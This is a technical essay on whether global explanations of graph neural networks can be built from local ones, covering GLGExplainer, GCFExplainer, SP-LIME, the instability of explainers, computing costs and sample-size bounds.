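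In these cases, however, much of the evidence about the rule comes from the model's predictions rather than the explanations. The class that the model gives to a graph with three motifs distinguishes "at least two" from "exactly two", but someone has to think of trying such a graph or happen to have one. The number of combinations also doubles with every additional motif. The 29 toxicophores that Kazius and co-workers derived have $2^{29}$ combinations, or about 537 million, while MUTAG has 4,337 molecules. Many of the combinations may be chemically impossible or irrelevant to the population, and a simple rule would need far fewer tests, but local explanations alone do not show which combinations can be skipped.

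A complete record of the model's behaviour is also not the same as an understanding of it. Calautti and colleagues observe that joining descriptions of all the instances in a class with "or" characterises a classifier exactly. They left "or" out of their language because such expressions can be exponentially long and hard for a user to understand.

Luo and colleagues' premise is therefore too strong as worded. Local explanations help with the general picture by suggesting which motifs to test, but they do not supply the rule that connects those motifs to the classes. Shin, Kim and Shin (2022) similarly say in *PAGE* that someone who wants to understand a GNN over a whole data set from instance-level explanations still has to extract the patterns they share and then aggregate them.

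## Combining many single-graph explanations into a general one

Software can do much of the work of finding shared patterns in local explanations. If it does this reliably, Luo and colleagues' first premise is much weaker, because a collection of explanations would be enough to build a general picture even though no single one would provide it. How well this works depends largely on whether the parts of different explanations correspond.

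### Tables, where every instance has the same columns

Yang and colleagues' decision tree starts from a contribution matrix with a row for each sample and a column for each input variable. The entry $c_j^i$ is how much variable $i$ contributed to the model's score for sample $j$, according to a local explainer such as LIME.

Each split in the tree divides the samples by the value of one variable, for example whether a document contains a certain word. The strength of the split is the difference between that variable's average contribution in the left group $S_L$ and in the right group $S_R$:

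$$G(\text{split}_i)=\frac{1}{|S_L|}\sum_{j\in S_L} c_j^i-\frac{1}{|S_R|}\sum_{j\in S_R} c_j^i.$$

If a word adds an average of 0.30 to the score where it occurs and nothing elsewhere, the split has a strength of 0.30. The algorithm tries every split, keeps the one with the largest absolute strength, and repeats the process within each group. Unlike an ordinary decision tree, which separates samples with different labels, this one separates samples in which the model uses a variable differently. Because later splits apply only within their own branch, the tree can show that a variable matters in one subgroup but not in another. Pruning then removes the branches with the weakest splits, and held-out samples determine the final tree's size.

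Yang and colleagues trained a random forest to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 92% accuracy. They then combined explanations of its individual predictions into a single tree. The most important words in that tree were "Posting", "Rutgers" and "com", which have nothing to do with either subject. Earlier explanations of single posts had raised the suspicion that predictions depended on irrelevant words, and the tree supported it for the whole collection. For tables and text, then, combining local explanations can reveal something general about a model.

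Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method has no measure of how faithfully the tree reproduces the model and no confidence intervals for the strength of a split. The contribution matrix is also hard to obtain when the input has no established features. To explain a network that recognises rooms, they first had to run a second network that divided each photograph into labelled objects, so that "sofa" or "cabinet" could serve as a column.

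SP-LIME, a companion to LIME, selects a few explanations instead of condensing them all. It assumes that a person will look at no more than $B$ explanations and tries to choose the most informative ones. Let $W_{ij}$ be the absolute weight of feature $j$ in the explanation of instance $i$. For text, SP-LIME gives each feature an importance of $I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$, and defines the coverage of a selection $V$ as the total importance of all the features that appear in it at least once:

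$$c(V)=\sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[\exists\, i\in V: W_{ij}>0\big]\; I_j.$$

The table gives an invented example with four documents and five words, where 1 means that the word appears in the document's explanation.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Document B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Document C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Document D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
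| Importance $I_j$ | 1 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

SP-LIME greedily adds the explanation that increases coverage most at each step. Documents B and C tie for the highest coverage, at 3.15. If SP-LIME picks B first, C would then add nothing, A would add 1 and D would add 2, so it picks D next. Together, B and D cover 5.15 out of a possible 6.15.

Finding the best selection is NP-hard in general, but the greedy procedure always reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best coverage possible with the same number of explanations. This holds because adding an explanation to a selection never increases coverage by more than adding it to a subset of that selection would.

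The guarantee is only about which features the user sees, so the user may still be unable to work out the rule. Suppose the columns are the house, grid and wheel motifs from BAMultiShapes. One explanation with a house and a grid and another with a house and a wheel together cover all three columns. A graph with all three motifs would add no coverage, but the user needs it to tell "at least two motifs" from "exactly two".

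### Molecules and brain networks

Unlike the columns of a table, bonds do not match up by position across molecules, because molecules differ in size and files list their atoms in an arbitrary order. Averaging the seventh entry of GNNExplainer's masks over all of MUTAG would therefore mix ring bonds with bonds to hydrogen and bonds in nitro groups.

For brain networks, by contrast, researchers divide the brain into regions using a standard atlas, and each region becomes a node. One widely used atlas has 90 regions, or 116 with the cerebellum. According to the review *Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, such atlases make it possible to compare subjects. The link between two given regions is the same entry in every patient's matrix, even if its strength differs.

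*BrainNNExplainer* (2021) uses this correspondence to learn one edge mask for all subjects. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Connectome-Based Brain Disorder Analysis*, do the same with a loss almost identical to GNNExplainer's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P_\Phi\big(Y=\hat{y}_n \mid G=W_n\odot\sigma(M)\big).$$

Here $W_n$ contains the connection strengths in subject $n$'s brain and $\hat{y}_n$ is the model's original prediction. All $N$ subjects share the mask $M$, so it has no index $n$. The penalties on the mask are the same as in GNNExplainer.

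One data set came from brain scans of 70 people, half of them with early HIV infection. The anterior cingulate, the paracingulate gyri and the inferior frontal gyrus were among the most important regions, as measured by the sum of the mask's weights at each region. Earlier studies had found differences in these regions in people with HIV, which makes the result medically plausible but does not test whether the mask describes the model correctly.

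In using a shared mask, Cui and colleagues also explicitly assume that people with the same disorder have similar patterns of connection. If a model used one set of connections for some patients and another set for the rest, a single mask would merge the two. *Investigating Brain Connectivity with Graph Neural Networks and GNNExplainer* (2022) instead computes separate masks for each person's graph, which takes more computation but lets researchers look for subgroups.

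Node features can supply shared columns even when the nodes do not correspond. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper and each column can record whether a certain word occurs in it. *GRAFT* chooses ten nodes per class that lie far apart in the model's internal representation. It computes how much each feature contributed to the prediction for each chosen node, then averages the absolute values into a profile of the class. The paper argues that averaging over every node in the class would dilute the informative signals, because many nodes are redundant.

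To test this, the researchers gave an artificial feature to 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the other nodes, then retrained the model. GRAFT ranked the feature among the top three for that class in all 11 combinations of data set and architecture, and first in nine of them. The feature often appeared in the profiles of other classes too. GRAFT did less well on a data set with 8,415 features, where a simple classifier given its features was 70.8% accurate, compared with 78.4% for one given the most frequent features in each class. These profiles also list words or other attributes but not how the nodes are connected, which GNN users often want to know.

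### GNNExplainer's class prototypes

Ying and colleagues knew that a single explanation does not describe a class, so their paper includes a method for combining the explanations of several nodes with the same predicted class. Because the graphs come with no correspondence between their nodes, the method has to match the nodes across graphs before it can average the explanations.

The method first chooses a reference node, usually the one whose final vector is closest to the average for the class. It then aligns each of the other explanations with the explanation of the reference node. Let $A_v$ and $X_v$ be the edges and node features of the explanation to be aligned, and $A^*$ and $X^*$ those of the reference. The method looks for a matrix $P$ that assigns the nodes of one to the nodes of the other with the least mismatch:

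$$\min_P\; \big|P^\top A_v P-A^*\big|+\big|P^\top X_v-X^*\big|.$$

The entries of $P$ can be fractions, so $P$ may match a node partly to one node and partly to another. Once the explanations are aligned, the method takes the median of each entry across them, and the resulting graph is the prototype of the class.

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that combining explanations is difficult, because the problem is closely related to finding the largest subgraph that several graphs share, which is NP-hard. Explanation subgraphs are small enough for a nearly optimal match to be practical, but noise and differences between neighbourhoods still make matching harder. They describe the method for sets of ten explanations and call for more research. Their evidence is an illustration from MUTAG, in which the prototype for mutagenic compounds contains an NO2 group.

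With the median, an edge stays in the prototype only if more than half of the explanations contain it. This removes an error that affects one or two explanations, but it also removes any pattern that the model relies on for only a minority of the class.

Suppose the three pairs of motifs in class 1 of BAMultiShapes are equally common, every local explanation is correct, and the reference graph has a house and a grid. With perfect alignment, the house and the grid each appear in two thirds of the explanations, but the wheel has no place of its own in the reference. The prototype is therefore a house with a grid, which corresponds to one of the wrong rules from the previous section. This summary is misleading despite correct explanations and perfect alignment, because a single typical graph cannot represent alternatives.

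### Explanations that change from run to run

Local explanations are not always correct or even consistent. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, tested GNNExplainer on a problem where they thought they knew the answer. They trained GNNs to distinguish Barabási–Albert graphs from Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which the links are placed at random. Every graph had 300 nodes, and each node came with four features:

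- its degree, or number of links
- the average degree of its neighbours
- its clustering coefficient, which measures how many of its neighbours are linked to each other
- its core number, the largest $k$ for which it belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least $k$ links

All the models reached 100% accuracy. The main difference between the two kinds of graph is how degree varies across nodes, so the researchers expected degree to be the most important feature. But GNNExplainer often rated neighbour degree and core number at least as highly as degree. The ratings changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the internal vectors and the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices). Only the clustering coefficient had a consistently low rating. The researchers found similar variation in models trained on randomly rewired versions of four real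 networks.

Some of these differences may reflect real differences between the models. In a Barabási–Albert graph where each new node brings three links, nearly every node has a core number of 3, while core numbers vary more in an Erdős–Rényi graph. A model could therefore tell the two types apart by core number instead of degree, and two equally accurate models could rely on different features. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov recognise that a new seed may change the GNN's solution, GNNExplainer's explanation, or both.

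Repeating the explanation with the model fixed would separate these causes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) defines stability this way, as the average similarity between pairs of explanations for the same input and model, where each similarity is calculated from the distance between the pair's normalised edge scores. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) also reports unstable results from GNNExplainer.

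LIME, which often supplies the rows of a contribution matrix, has the same weakness. *Regional Explanations* (2026) attributes differences between LIME runs to the random generation of altered inputs. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes running LIME 100 times on each of several data points and recording the three features selected each time. The selected features varied and were not always the ones that mattered near the data point.

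Averaging can reduce some of these errors. If $n$ explanations have independent random errors with standard deviation $s$, the error of their average has standard deviation $s/\sqrt{n}$, so averaging a hundred explanations reduces it to a tenth of $s$. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the explanations share. If LIME consistently misses a feature that matters, the average of its explanations will miss it too.

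The results from random graphs suggest that shared variation matters in practice. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov averaged the ratings over all the nodes in each graph and compared the means over whole classes of graphs. These means still changed with the seed, so the variation did not come only from independent errors on individual graphs. Averaging over seeds as well would give a steadier number, but if the seeds produced models that work differently, that number would describe a family of models and not the one in use.

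Yang and colleagues faced a similar problem with a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Earlier work had found that the model's built-in explanations changed when it was retrained. The tree Yang's team built from those explanations looked medically sensible, with a recent record of palliative care as the strongest sign of high mortality. The tree may have captured a stable pattern despite the noise, but without confidence intervals, readers can't tell from the tree alone.

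### Choosing a few counterfactual graphs for a whole class

Explanations of graphs can also be summarised by using a measure of distance in place of the columns that graphs lack. *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Kosan and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to counterfactual graphs. A local counterfactual explainer takes a graph that the model puts in an undesired class, such as "mutagenic", and finds a similar graph that the model puts in the desired class. The difference between the two is a possible remedy, or recourse. Like Yang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues object that nobody can review thousands of such results. Their method, GCFExplainer, searches for a small set of counterfactual graphs that works for as many inputs as possible.

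Distance here means graph edit distance, the smallest number of edits that turns one graph into the other. An edit adds or removes a node or an edge, or relabels a node. Dividing by the total number of nodes and edges in both graphs gives a normalised distance $d$. For example, formaldehyde has four atoms and three bonds, and formic acid has five atoms and four bonds. Relabelling one of formaldehyde's hydrogens as oxygen and attaching a new hydrogen to it gives formic acid. This takes three edits, so the normalised distance is $3/16$, or about 0.19.

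A set of counterfactual graphs $\mathbb{C}$ covers an input graph if at least one of them lies within a chosen distance $\theta$. Its coverage is the share of the inputs $\mathbb{G}$ for which this is true:

$$\text{coverage}(\mathbb{C})=\frac{\big|\{G\in\mathbb{G}:\min_{C\in\mathbb{C}} d(G,C)\leq\theta\}\big|}{|\mathbb{G}|}.$$

The task is to find the $k$ counterfactual graphs with the highest coverage. The main experiment used $k = 10$ and a distance threshold of $\theta = 0.1$. At that threshold, formic acid is too far from formaldehyde to count. Two molecules of average size in MUTAG can differ by up to about 12 edits.

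Huang and colleagues prove that the task is NP-hard, so GCFExplainer searches for a good answer without guaranteeing the best one. It treats all possible graphs as points on a map, where neighbouring points differ by a single edit, and takes a random walk across it. The probability of moving from a graph $u$ to a neighbour $v$ is proportional to $I(v)\,N(v)$. The count $N(v)$ records earlier visits to $v$, and only graphs in the desired class add to their count. Popular graphs therefore become more popular, and the walk tends to settle on one representative in each region of the map. The other factor measures how useful the graph would be:

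$$I(v)=p_\phi(v)\big(\alpha\,\text{coverage}(\{v\})+(1-\alpha)\,\text{gain}(v;\mathbb{S})\big).$$

In this formula, $p_\phi(v)$ is the model's probability that $v$ belongs to the desired class, and the gain is the coverage that $v$ would add to the current candidates $\mathbb{S}$. The weight $\alpha$ balances a graph's own coverage against this gain. At each step, the walk also has a 10% chance of jumping back to one of the input graphs, most likely one that few candidates cover so far.

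After 50,000 steps, the graphs the walk visited most become the final candidates, and a greedy procedure like SP-LIME's selects ten of them. The selection has the same $1-1/e$ guarantee, but only relative to the best ten graphs in the candidate pool, which may exclude good graphs that the walk missed.

The comparison with local explanations used two existing explainers, RCExplainer and Tan and colleagues' CFF, which optimises for both sufficiency and necessity. Each generated counterfactuals for individual graphs, and the same greedy procedure then chose the best ten from each. A third baseline used ten real graphs of the desired class, chosen from the data set. The table gives the share of graphs that each set of ten covered.

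| Source of the ten graphs | NCI1 | Mutagenicity | AIDS | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real graphs of the desired class | 16.54% | 28.96% | 0.41% | 8.47% |
| RCExplainer, then greedy selection | 15.22% | 31.99% | 8.96% | 8.74% |
| CFF, then greedy selection | 17.61% | 30.43% | 3.39% | 3.83% |
| GCFExplainer | 27.85% | 37.08% | 14.66% | 10.93% |

GCFExplainer had the highest coverage on all four data sets. Huang and colleagues report a 46.9% gain over RCExplainer, which is the average of four relative gains ranging from 16% on Mutagenicity to 83% on NCI1. The absolute gains were between 2.2 and 12.6 percentage points.

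Even so, most graphs remained uncovered, from 63% on Mutagenicity to 89% on Proteins. How serious this is depends on the threshold. The median distance from a Mutagenicity graph to the nearest of the ten was 0.1135, so a slightly looser threshold would have covered half of them. For Proteins the median was 0.1856. Larger sets also covered more graphs, but gave users more to look at.

An example from the AIDS data set shows why local counterfactuals may combine poorly. Huang and colleagues took four similar molecules that the model classified as inactive against HIV. The local explainers removed two edges from each molecule, but in different places, so each resulting graph was more than five edits from the other three molecules. GCFExplainer found a single graph within four edits of all four. It contained an aldehyde group where the molecules had ketones or ethers, which suggests a general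 pattern in how the model classifies them. Because GCFExplainer outputs a graph rather than a rule, a chemist still has to identify that pattern.

The gap in coverage has at least two possible causes. The local explainers searched for the counterfactual closest to one graph, whether or not it was close to any others. They also could only delete edges, whereas GCFExplainer could add or remove nodes and edges and change labels. A molecule that has only lost two bonds keeps the original's other peculiarities, so it is unlikely to be close to many other molecules.

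Huang and colleagues' ablation study, which removed parts of GCFExplainer in turn, offers some evidence that extra edits alone do not account for the method's advantage. Without the importance function $I(v)$, the search could still use every kind of edit, but coverage fell to 13.29% on NCI1, 29.16% on Mutagenicity, 4.54% on AIDS and 6.83% on Proteins, all below RCExplainer's figures. However, the importance function also steers the walk towards graphs in the desired class, so removing it changes more than how strongly the search favours coverage. The published experiments do not include a cleaner test, such as restricting GCFExplainer to deleting edges or giving a local explainer the full range of edits before the greedy selection.

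The comparison shows that picking the best ten outputs from these local explainers works less well than searching for a general set from the start. The ranking among global methods is less settled. *COMRECGC* (2025), which looks for changes shared by many graphs, reports coverage comparable to GCFExplainer's on NCI1, Mutagenicity and AIDS with ten explanations.

### Turning local explanations into a logical formula

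The strongest case for combining local explanations is GLGExplainer, the method that Azzolin and colleagues introduced along with BAMultiShapes. Its output is a logical formula for each class, so it can express alternatives and combinations that a prototype cannot. The method has four steps:

1. A local explainer assigns a weight to every edge of every graph. A threshold removes the edges with low weights, and each connected piece that remains counts as a separate local explanation. A graph with a house and a grid would ideally produce two pieces.
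2. A small GNN converts each piece into a vector of ten numbers. During training, pieces with a similar role end up close together.
3. The method learns a fixed number of reference points, called prototypes, among these vectors. Each one represents a concept, such as "house" or "nitro group". A piece's concept vector records how close it is to each prototype, and the method rounds this to a single choice.
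4. For each graph, the method combines the concept vectors of all the pieces into one list that states which concepts are present. A further network learns to predict the original GNN's output from this list, and the formula comes from its truth table.

The clustering in steps 2 and 3 compensates for the lack of shared columns. The seventh bond in one molecule doesn't have to match anything in another, as long as the method can detect that both contain a nitro group. "Contains a nitro group" then becomes a column with a value for every molecule.

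Suppose BAMultiShapes has one concept for each motif. A graph with a house and a grid gives the list (1, 1, 0) for house, grid and wheel. If the final network assigns this list to class 1, that class's formula includes the clause "house and grid and not wheel". The formula joins all such clauses with "or". Because the clauses can contain "not", the formula can express the absence of a motif, which an explanation subgraph cannot.

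The training loss has three parts. One penalises differences between the final network's predictions and the GNN's. The other two keep each prototype close to at least one local explanation and each local explanation close to at least one prototype. The rounding in step 3 more than doubled the formulas' fidelity.

Azzolin and colleagues tested the method on BAMultiShapes, Mutagenicity and a new data set called the Hospital Interaction Network, which comes from sensors that recorded face-to-face contacts in a geriatric ward in Lyon. Each of its 1,760 graphs shows the contacts within three steps of one doctor or nurse, and the GNN must predict which of the two that person is. The table gives results on test data, and its middle columns are averages over five runs.

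| Data set | Accuracy of the published formulas | Mean accuracy of formulas | Mean fidelity to the GNN | Accuracy of the GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Hospital Interaction Network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Accuracy here means agreement between the formulas and the true labels, so it does not directly measure how well the formulas describe the GNN, which also makes mistakes. Fidelity compares the GNN's predictions with those of the final network in step 4, not with those of the formula itself. With the rounding in place, the two measures were closely matched.

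On BAMultiShapes, the result comes close to the general picture that Luo and colleagues thought local explanations could not provide. The formulas recovered the combinations of two motifs and reproduced the GNN's mistake on graphs with all three. One of the six concepts was less clear-cut than the others. It grouped pieces that contained at least two motifs, which occur only in class 1. The GNN's predictions partly shape the concepts during training, so the clusters do not always correspond to single motifs.

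The formula for Mutagenicity is much simpler. It has two concepts, the nitro group and "others", and in effect classifies a molecule as mutagenic if it has a nitro group. This is a statement about a population, but the final network disagreed with the GNN on about 19% of test molecules. The formula omits amino groups, which Luo and colleagues also counted as a correct explanation. Allowing more concepts barely helped. On validation data, fidelity was 0.83 with two concepts, 0.84 with six and 0.79 with eight.

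Some of the remaining gap may come from how step 4 combines the concept vectors. It takes the maximum of each entry, so a molecule with one nitro group and a molecule with three produce the same combined vector. This loses any rule that depends on the number of groups, even if every local explanation is perfect.

The method also needs a good threshold in step 1. For Mutagenicity, Azzolin and colleagues chose the value that best recovered the motifs they already knew to be relevant. That would not be possible for a model whose relevant motifs are unknown. For the other two data sets, they used an automatic rule that sorts the weights and cuts where a weight differs from the previous one by at least 40%.

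A high fidelity score does not guarantee useful rules. *LogicXGNN* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce GraphTrail, another method that expresses a GNN's behaviour as symbolic rules. The rules depended on random elements of the procedure, and some were trivial or chemically invalid even when the fidelity was correct. Combining local explanations into general rules may therefore not remove instability.

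Azzolin and colleagues made the most successful attempt to build a general explanation from local ones, but they acknowledge that their results depend on the local explainer. If its explanations contain no pattern specific to a class, no formula built from them can reproduce the model. They therefore suggest using fidelity to judge the quality of local explanations, though a low score could also mean that the rule involves counts or that the threshold was wrong. For their experiments they chose PGExplainer, which Luo and colleagues had proposed as an alternative to GNNExplainer, partly because it can mark several separate motifs in one graph.

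## The cost of explaining millions of graphs one at a time

GLGExplainer and similar methods can only combine existing local explanations. Luo and colleagues' second premise is that producing these one by one can take prohibitively long when there are millions of instances. That time includes both computer time to generate the explanations and human time to read them. A faster explainer reduces only the computer time.

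### How the computation grows

In each layer of a GNN, messages travel along every edge in both directions. A molecule with 31 bonds needs 62 messages per layer, or 186 in a three-layer network. The time to run the network once therefore grows in proportion to the number of edges, written $O(|E|)$. Updating the nodes also takes time, but it doesn't change the growth rate because a connected graph has at most one more node than it has edges.

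At every optimisation step, GNNExplainer runs the network forward and then works backwards through it to find how to adjust the mask. The backward pass multiplies the computation per step by a roughly constant factor, so an explanation with $T$ steps takes $O(T|E|)$ time. At 300 steps, the molecule with 31 bonds needs 55,800 messages in the forward passes alone.

A trained shared explainer, such as PGExplainer, needs one run of the GNN and one calculation per edge, so Luo and colleagues give its cost as $O(|E|)$. This leaves out training. If the shared explainer trains for $K$ passes over $n$ graphs and then explains $N$ graphs of similar size, the totals are roughly

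$$\text{re-optimising: } N\,T\,|E| \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } (nK+N)\,|E|.$$

In experiments on molecules, *TopoSHAP* (Papillon and Miolane, 2026) ran GNNExplainer for 1,000 steps per molecule and trained PGExplainer for 30 passes over at most 1,000 graphs. That training takes at most 30,000 steps on single graphs, as many as GNNExplainer needs for 30 molecules. A step may not take the same amount of computation in both methods, but by this count PGExplainer needs less computation in total long before the population reaches a million.

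Preparation can take longer for other kinds of data. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) reports that TempME, a trained explainer for networks whose links have timestamps, needed several hours of preprocessing. After that, it took about 1.1 seconds per explanation, the fastest in the comparison.

### Published running times

Huang and colleagues reported how long each method in their comparison took to generate counterfactual graphs. GCFExplainer-S is a variant that examines at most 10,000 neighbouring graphs at each step.

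| Method | NCI1 | Mutagenicity | AIDS | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCExplainer | 30,454 | 52,549 | 29,047 | 8,444 |
| CFF | 22,794 | 31,749 | 21,296 | 6,412 |
| GCFExplainer | 19,817 | 24,006 | 2,615 | 19,246 |
| GCFExplainer-S | 19,365 | 18,798 | 2,539 | 7,429 |

The table gives no unit for running time, but seconds are the most plausible. RCExplainer's run on Mutagenicity would then have taken 14.6 hours, whereas in minutes it would have taken over a month. Huang and colleagues also do not say how many graphs each run covered. If each run covered all 4,308 graphs in their version of Mutagenicity, RCExplainer took about 12 seconds per graph, and a million graphs would take 141 days on one machine. But their task only concerns graphs that the model puts in the undesired class. If those were half of the total, the figures would double to 24 seconds and 282 days.

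RCExplainer is also a poor example of a method that starts afresh for each graph, because part of its running time goes to training, just once, a network that it shares across graphs. CFF does optimise separately for each graph. If its run covered all 4,308 graphs, it took 7.4 seconds per graph, and a million graphs would take 85 days at that rate.

*Global Graph Counterfactual Explanation* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a much shorter time for GNNExplainer, which it adapts to produce counterfactuals. The adapted method took 114.54 seconds on Mutagenicity, again for an unstated number of graphs. A million graphs would take 7.4 hours if that time covers the whole data set, or about 30 hours if it covers only the quarter held out for testing.

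Times per explanation are easier to extrapolate to millions of graphs. *Measuring What Matters* timed eight explainers on predictions about nodes and edges. GNNExplainer averaged 0.87 seconds per explanation for node classification and up to 2.74 seconds for the other tasks. The simplest gradient methods, which need only one forward and one backward pass through the network, took 0.01 to 0.03 seconds. Papillon and Miolane timed SubgraphX, which searches through connected subgraphs and runs the model many times to score each one, at about 21 to 52 seconds per molecule on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor.

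| Method | Seconds per explanation | A million explanations on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient methods | 0.01–0.03 | 3–8 hours |
| GNNExplainer | 0.87–2.74 | 10–32 days |
| TempME, after preprocessing | 1.1 | 13 days |
| CFF, if its run covered 4,308 graphs | 7.4 | 85 days |
| SubgraphX | 21–52 | 243–602 days |

These times come from different machines, models and tasks, so only the large differences are meaningful. GNNExplainer's total could also be higher in practice, because its results vary between runs and *Measuring What Matters* advises running such methods several times before relying on them. Five runs per instance would increase the total from 10 days to 50.

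The gradient methods also explain one instance at a time, and they would explain a million instances overnight. The computing time that Luo and colleagues describe therefore comes from running a new optimisation for every instance, not from explaining instances separately.

The faster methods are not necessarily less accurate. *Measuring What Matters* deleted edges in the order an explainer ranked them and counted how often this made the model's output fall faster than deleting edges in random order. For node classification, GNNExplainer scored 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input value by the output's sensitivity to it, scored 0.86.

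Results on molecules are more mixed. In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how well explainers ranked the bonds of known motifs above other bonds. Saliency, another simple gradient method, beat GNNExplainer on six of eight tasks. On one of the other two, recognising a carbon chain together with a carbon–oxygen group, Saliency scored 34%, well below the 50% expected from random rankings.

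A global method does not always run faster than a local one. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, GCFExplainer was about eight times faster than CFF on AIDS but three times slower on Proteins. In a comparison by He and colleagues, GCFExplainer took 43 times as long as GNNExplainer on Mutagenicity, even though they limited it to 1,000 steps instead of the original 50,000. Its running time also grows with the population. The running time is $O(Mhn+kn)$, where $M$ is the number of steps, $h$ is the number of neighbouring graphs examined at each step, $n$ is the number of input graphs and $k$ is the number of graphs in the final set. If the number of steps stays the same, the search takes about ten times as long with ten times as many input graphs.

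### Which populations have millions of instances

Luo and colleagues cite a 2018 paper for "millions of instances." It describes PinSage, a recommender system at Pinterest, where users save images (pins) to collections (boards). PinSage works on one graph with about three billion nodes that represent pins and boards, so the citation supports a claim about nodes but not about millions of separate graphs. This is consistent with their introduction, where they call GNNExplainer impractical when "plenty of nodes" need explaining.

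At 0.87 seconds per node, one machine would take about 83 years to explain all three billion nodes. The time per node could be much longer, because $|E|$ is now the number of edges in the node's computation graph. If every node leads to ten new ones, three layers of message passing involve 1,110 edges, about 36 times as many as in a molecule with 31 bonds.

Collections of millions of separate graphs also exist. *NICE* uses tasks from the B-XAIC benchmark, whose molecules come from ChEMBL 35, a database of about 2.5 million drug-like molecules. At the speeds above, GNNExplainer would need 25 to 79 days on one machine to explain predictions for the whole database, compared with one to three hours for MUTAG.

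### The time it takes to read the explanations

Reading a million explanations at one minute each would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Even reading the explanations for MUTAG would take 72 hours. PGExplainer does not shorten the reading time, because it also produces one explanation per instance.

Huang and colleagues argue that local counterfactual methods cause information overload. These methods produce at least one counterfactual graph per input, so the number of graphs to read grows with the data set. Counterfactual explanations are meant to give people insights they can understand, but nobody can take in thousands or millions of graphs, even if each one is clear. Huang and colleagues therefore measure the interpretability of a global explanation by its size.

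The number of explanations is only part of the reading time, however. He and colleagues accept the argument about overload but object that a small set of whole graphs still leaves people to work out what to change and where. They measure how scattered the changes are by counting the separate pieces they form in each graph. If $\bar{c}$ is the average number of pieces, their score is

$$\text{comprehensibility}=\frac{1}{\bar{c}-0.9}.$$

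Changes that always form a single piece score 10, and changes in two pieces score about 0.9. On Mutagenicity, GNNExplainer scored 0.12, or roughly 9 pieces, and GCFExplainer scored 0.05, or roughly 21. The method from He and colleagues, which replaces one subgraph with another, scored 1.11, or just under two pieces. GCFExplainer might have done better with its usual number of steps. Even so, one minute per explanation is probably too little to understand changes in 21 places, and ten such graphs could take longer to understand than ten local explanations.

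Software such as GLGExplainer can take over some of the reading, but this does not reduce the time needed to compute the explanations.

### Running the work in parallel

GNNExplainer optimises each mask independently, so many machines can share the work. A job of 141 machine-days takes about 3.4 hours on 1,000 machines. A million GNNExplainer explanations would take between 2.4 and 7.6 hours on 100 machines.

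One processor can also work on many molecules at once if a program treats them as unconnected parts of one large graph. No messages pass between them, and each has its own mask. This makes better use of hardware that a single molecule would leave mostly idle.

Parallel machines shorten the wait but do not reduce the total computation. Whether the cost is prohibitive depends on the budget and how often the job has to run. A company that retrains its model every week would need new explanations every week.

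Reading the explanations is harder to divide. A hundred people could read a million explanations in 167 hours each, but each would see only 1% of the population. Someone would still have to combine what they noticed, and a pattern spread thinly across the portions might not stand out in any of them.

### Explaining a sample

The stronger objection to the cost premise is that a general picture does not require an explanation of every instance. Suppose a researcher wants to know in what share $p$ of a population the explanation marks a nitro group. The researcher can explain $n$ instances chosen at random and use the share in the sample, $\hat{p}$, as an estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance of a large error:

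$$\Pr\big(|\hat{p}-p|\geq\varepsilon\big)\leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an estimate within two percentage points at 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n\geq\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 0.02^2}\approx 4{,}612.$$

This guarantee holds for any value of $p$. The more common formula relies on the bell-shaped normal distribution as an approximation and gives a smaller sample, even in the least favourable case of $p=0.5$:

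$$n\approx\frac{1.96^2\times 0.5\times 0.5}{0.02^2}=2{,}401.$$

Neither formula includes the population size, so about 4,600 explanations are enough for a million molecules or three billion nodes if the selection is random. GNNExplainer could produce them in one to four hours on one machine, and a person could read them in 77 hours. If software can check for the nitro group, nobody has to read them. For common patterns, then, local explanations don't take a prohibitive amount of time.

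The sample has to be larger if the researcher wants separate estimates for subgroups. The same precision in each of 20 chemical families would take about 92,000 explanations. It also has to be larger for rare patterns. If a pattern occurs in a share $p$ of the population, the chance that $n$ random instances all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. Keeping this chance to 5% or less requires

$$n\geq\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

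The table shows the resulting sample sizes. Computing times are based on GNNExplainer's 0.87 to 2.74 seconds per explanation, and reading times are based on one minute per explanation.

| How common the pattern is | Explanations needed | Computing time on one machine | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 4–14 minutes | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 0.7–2.3 hours | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 7–23 hours | 499 hours |
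| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 3–10 days | 4,993 hours |

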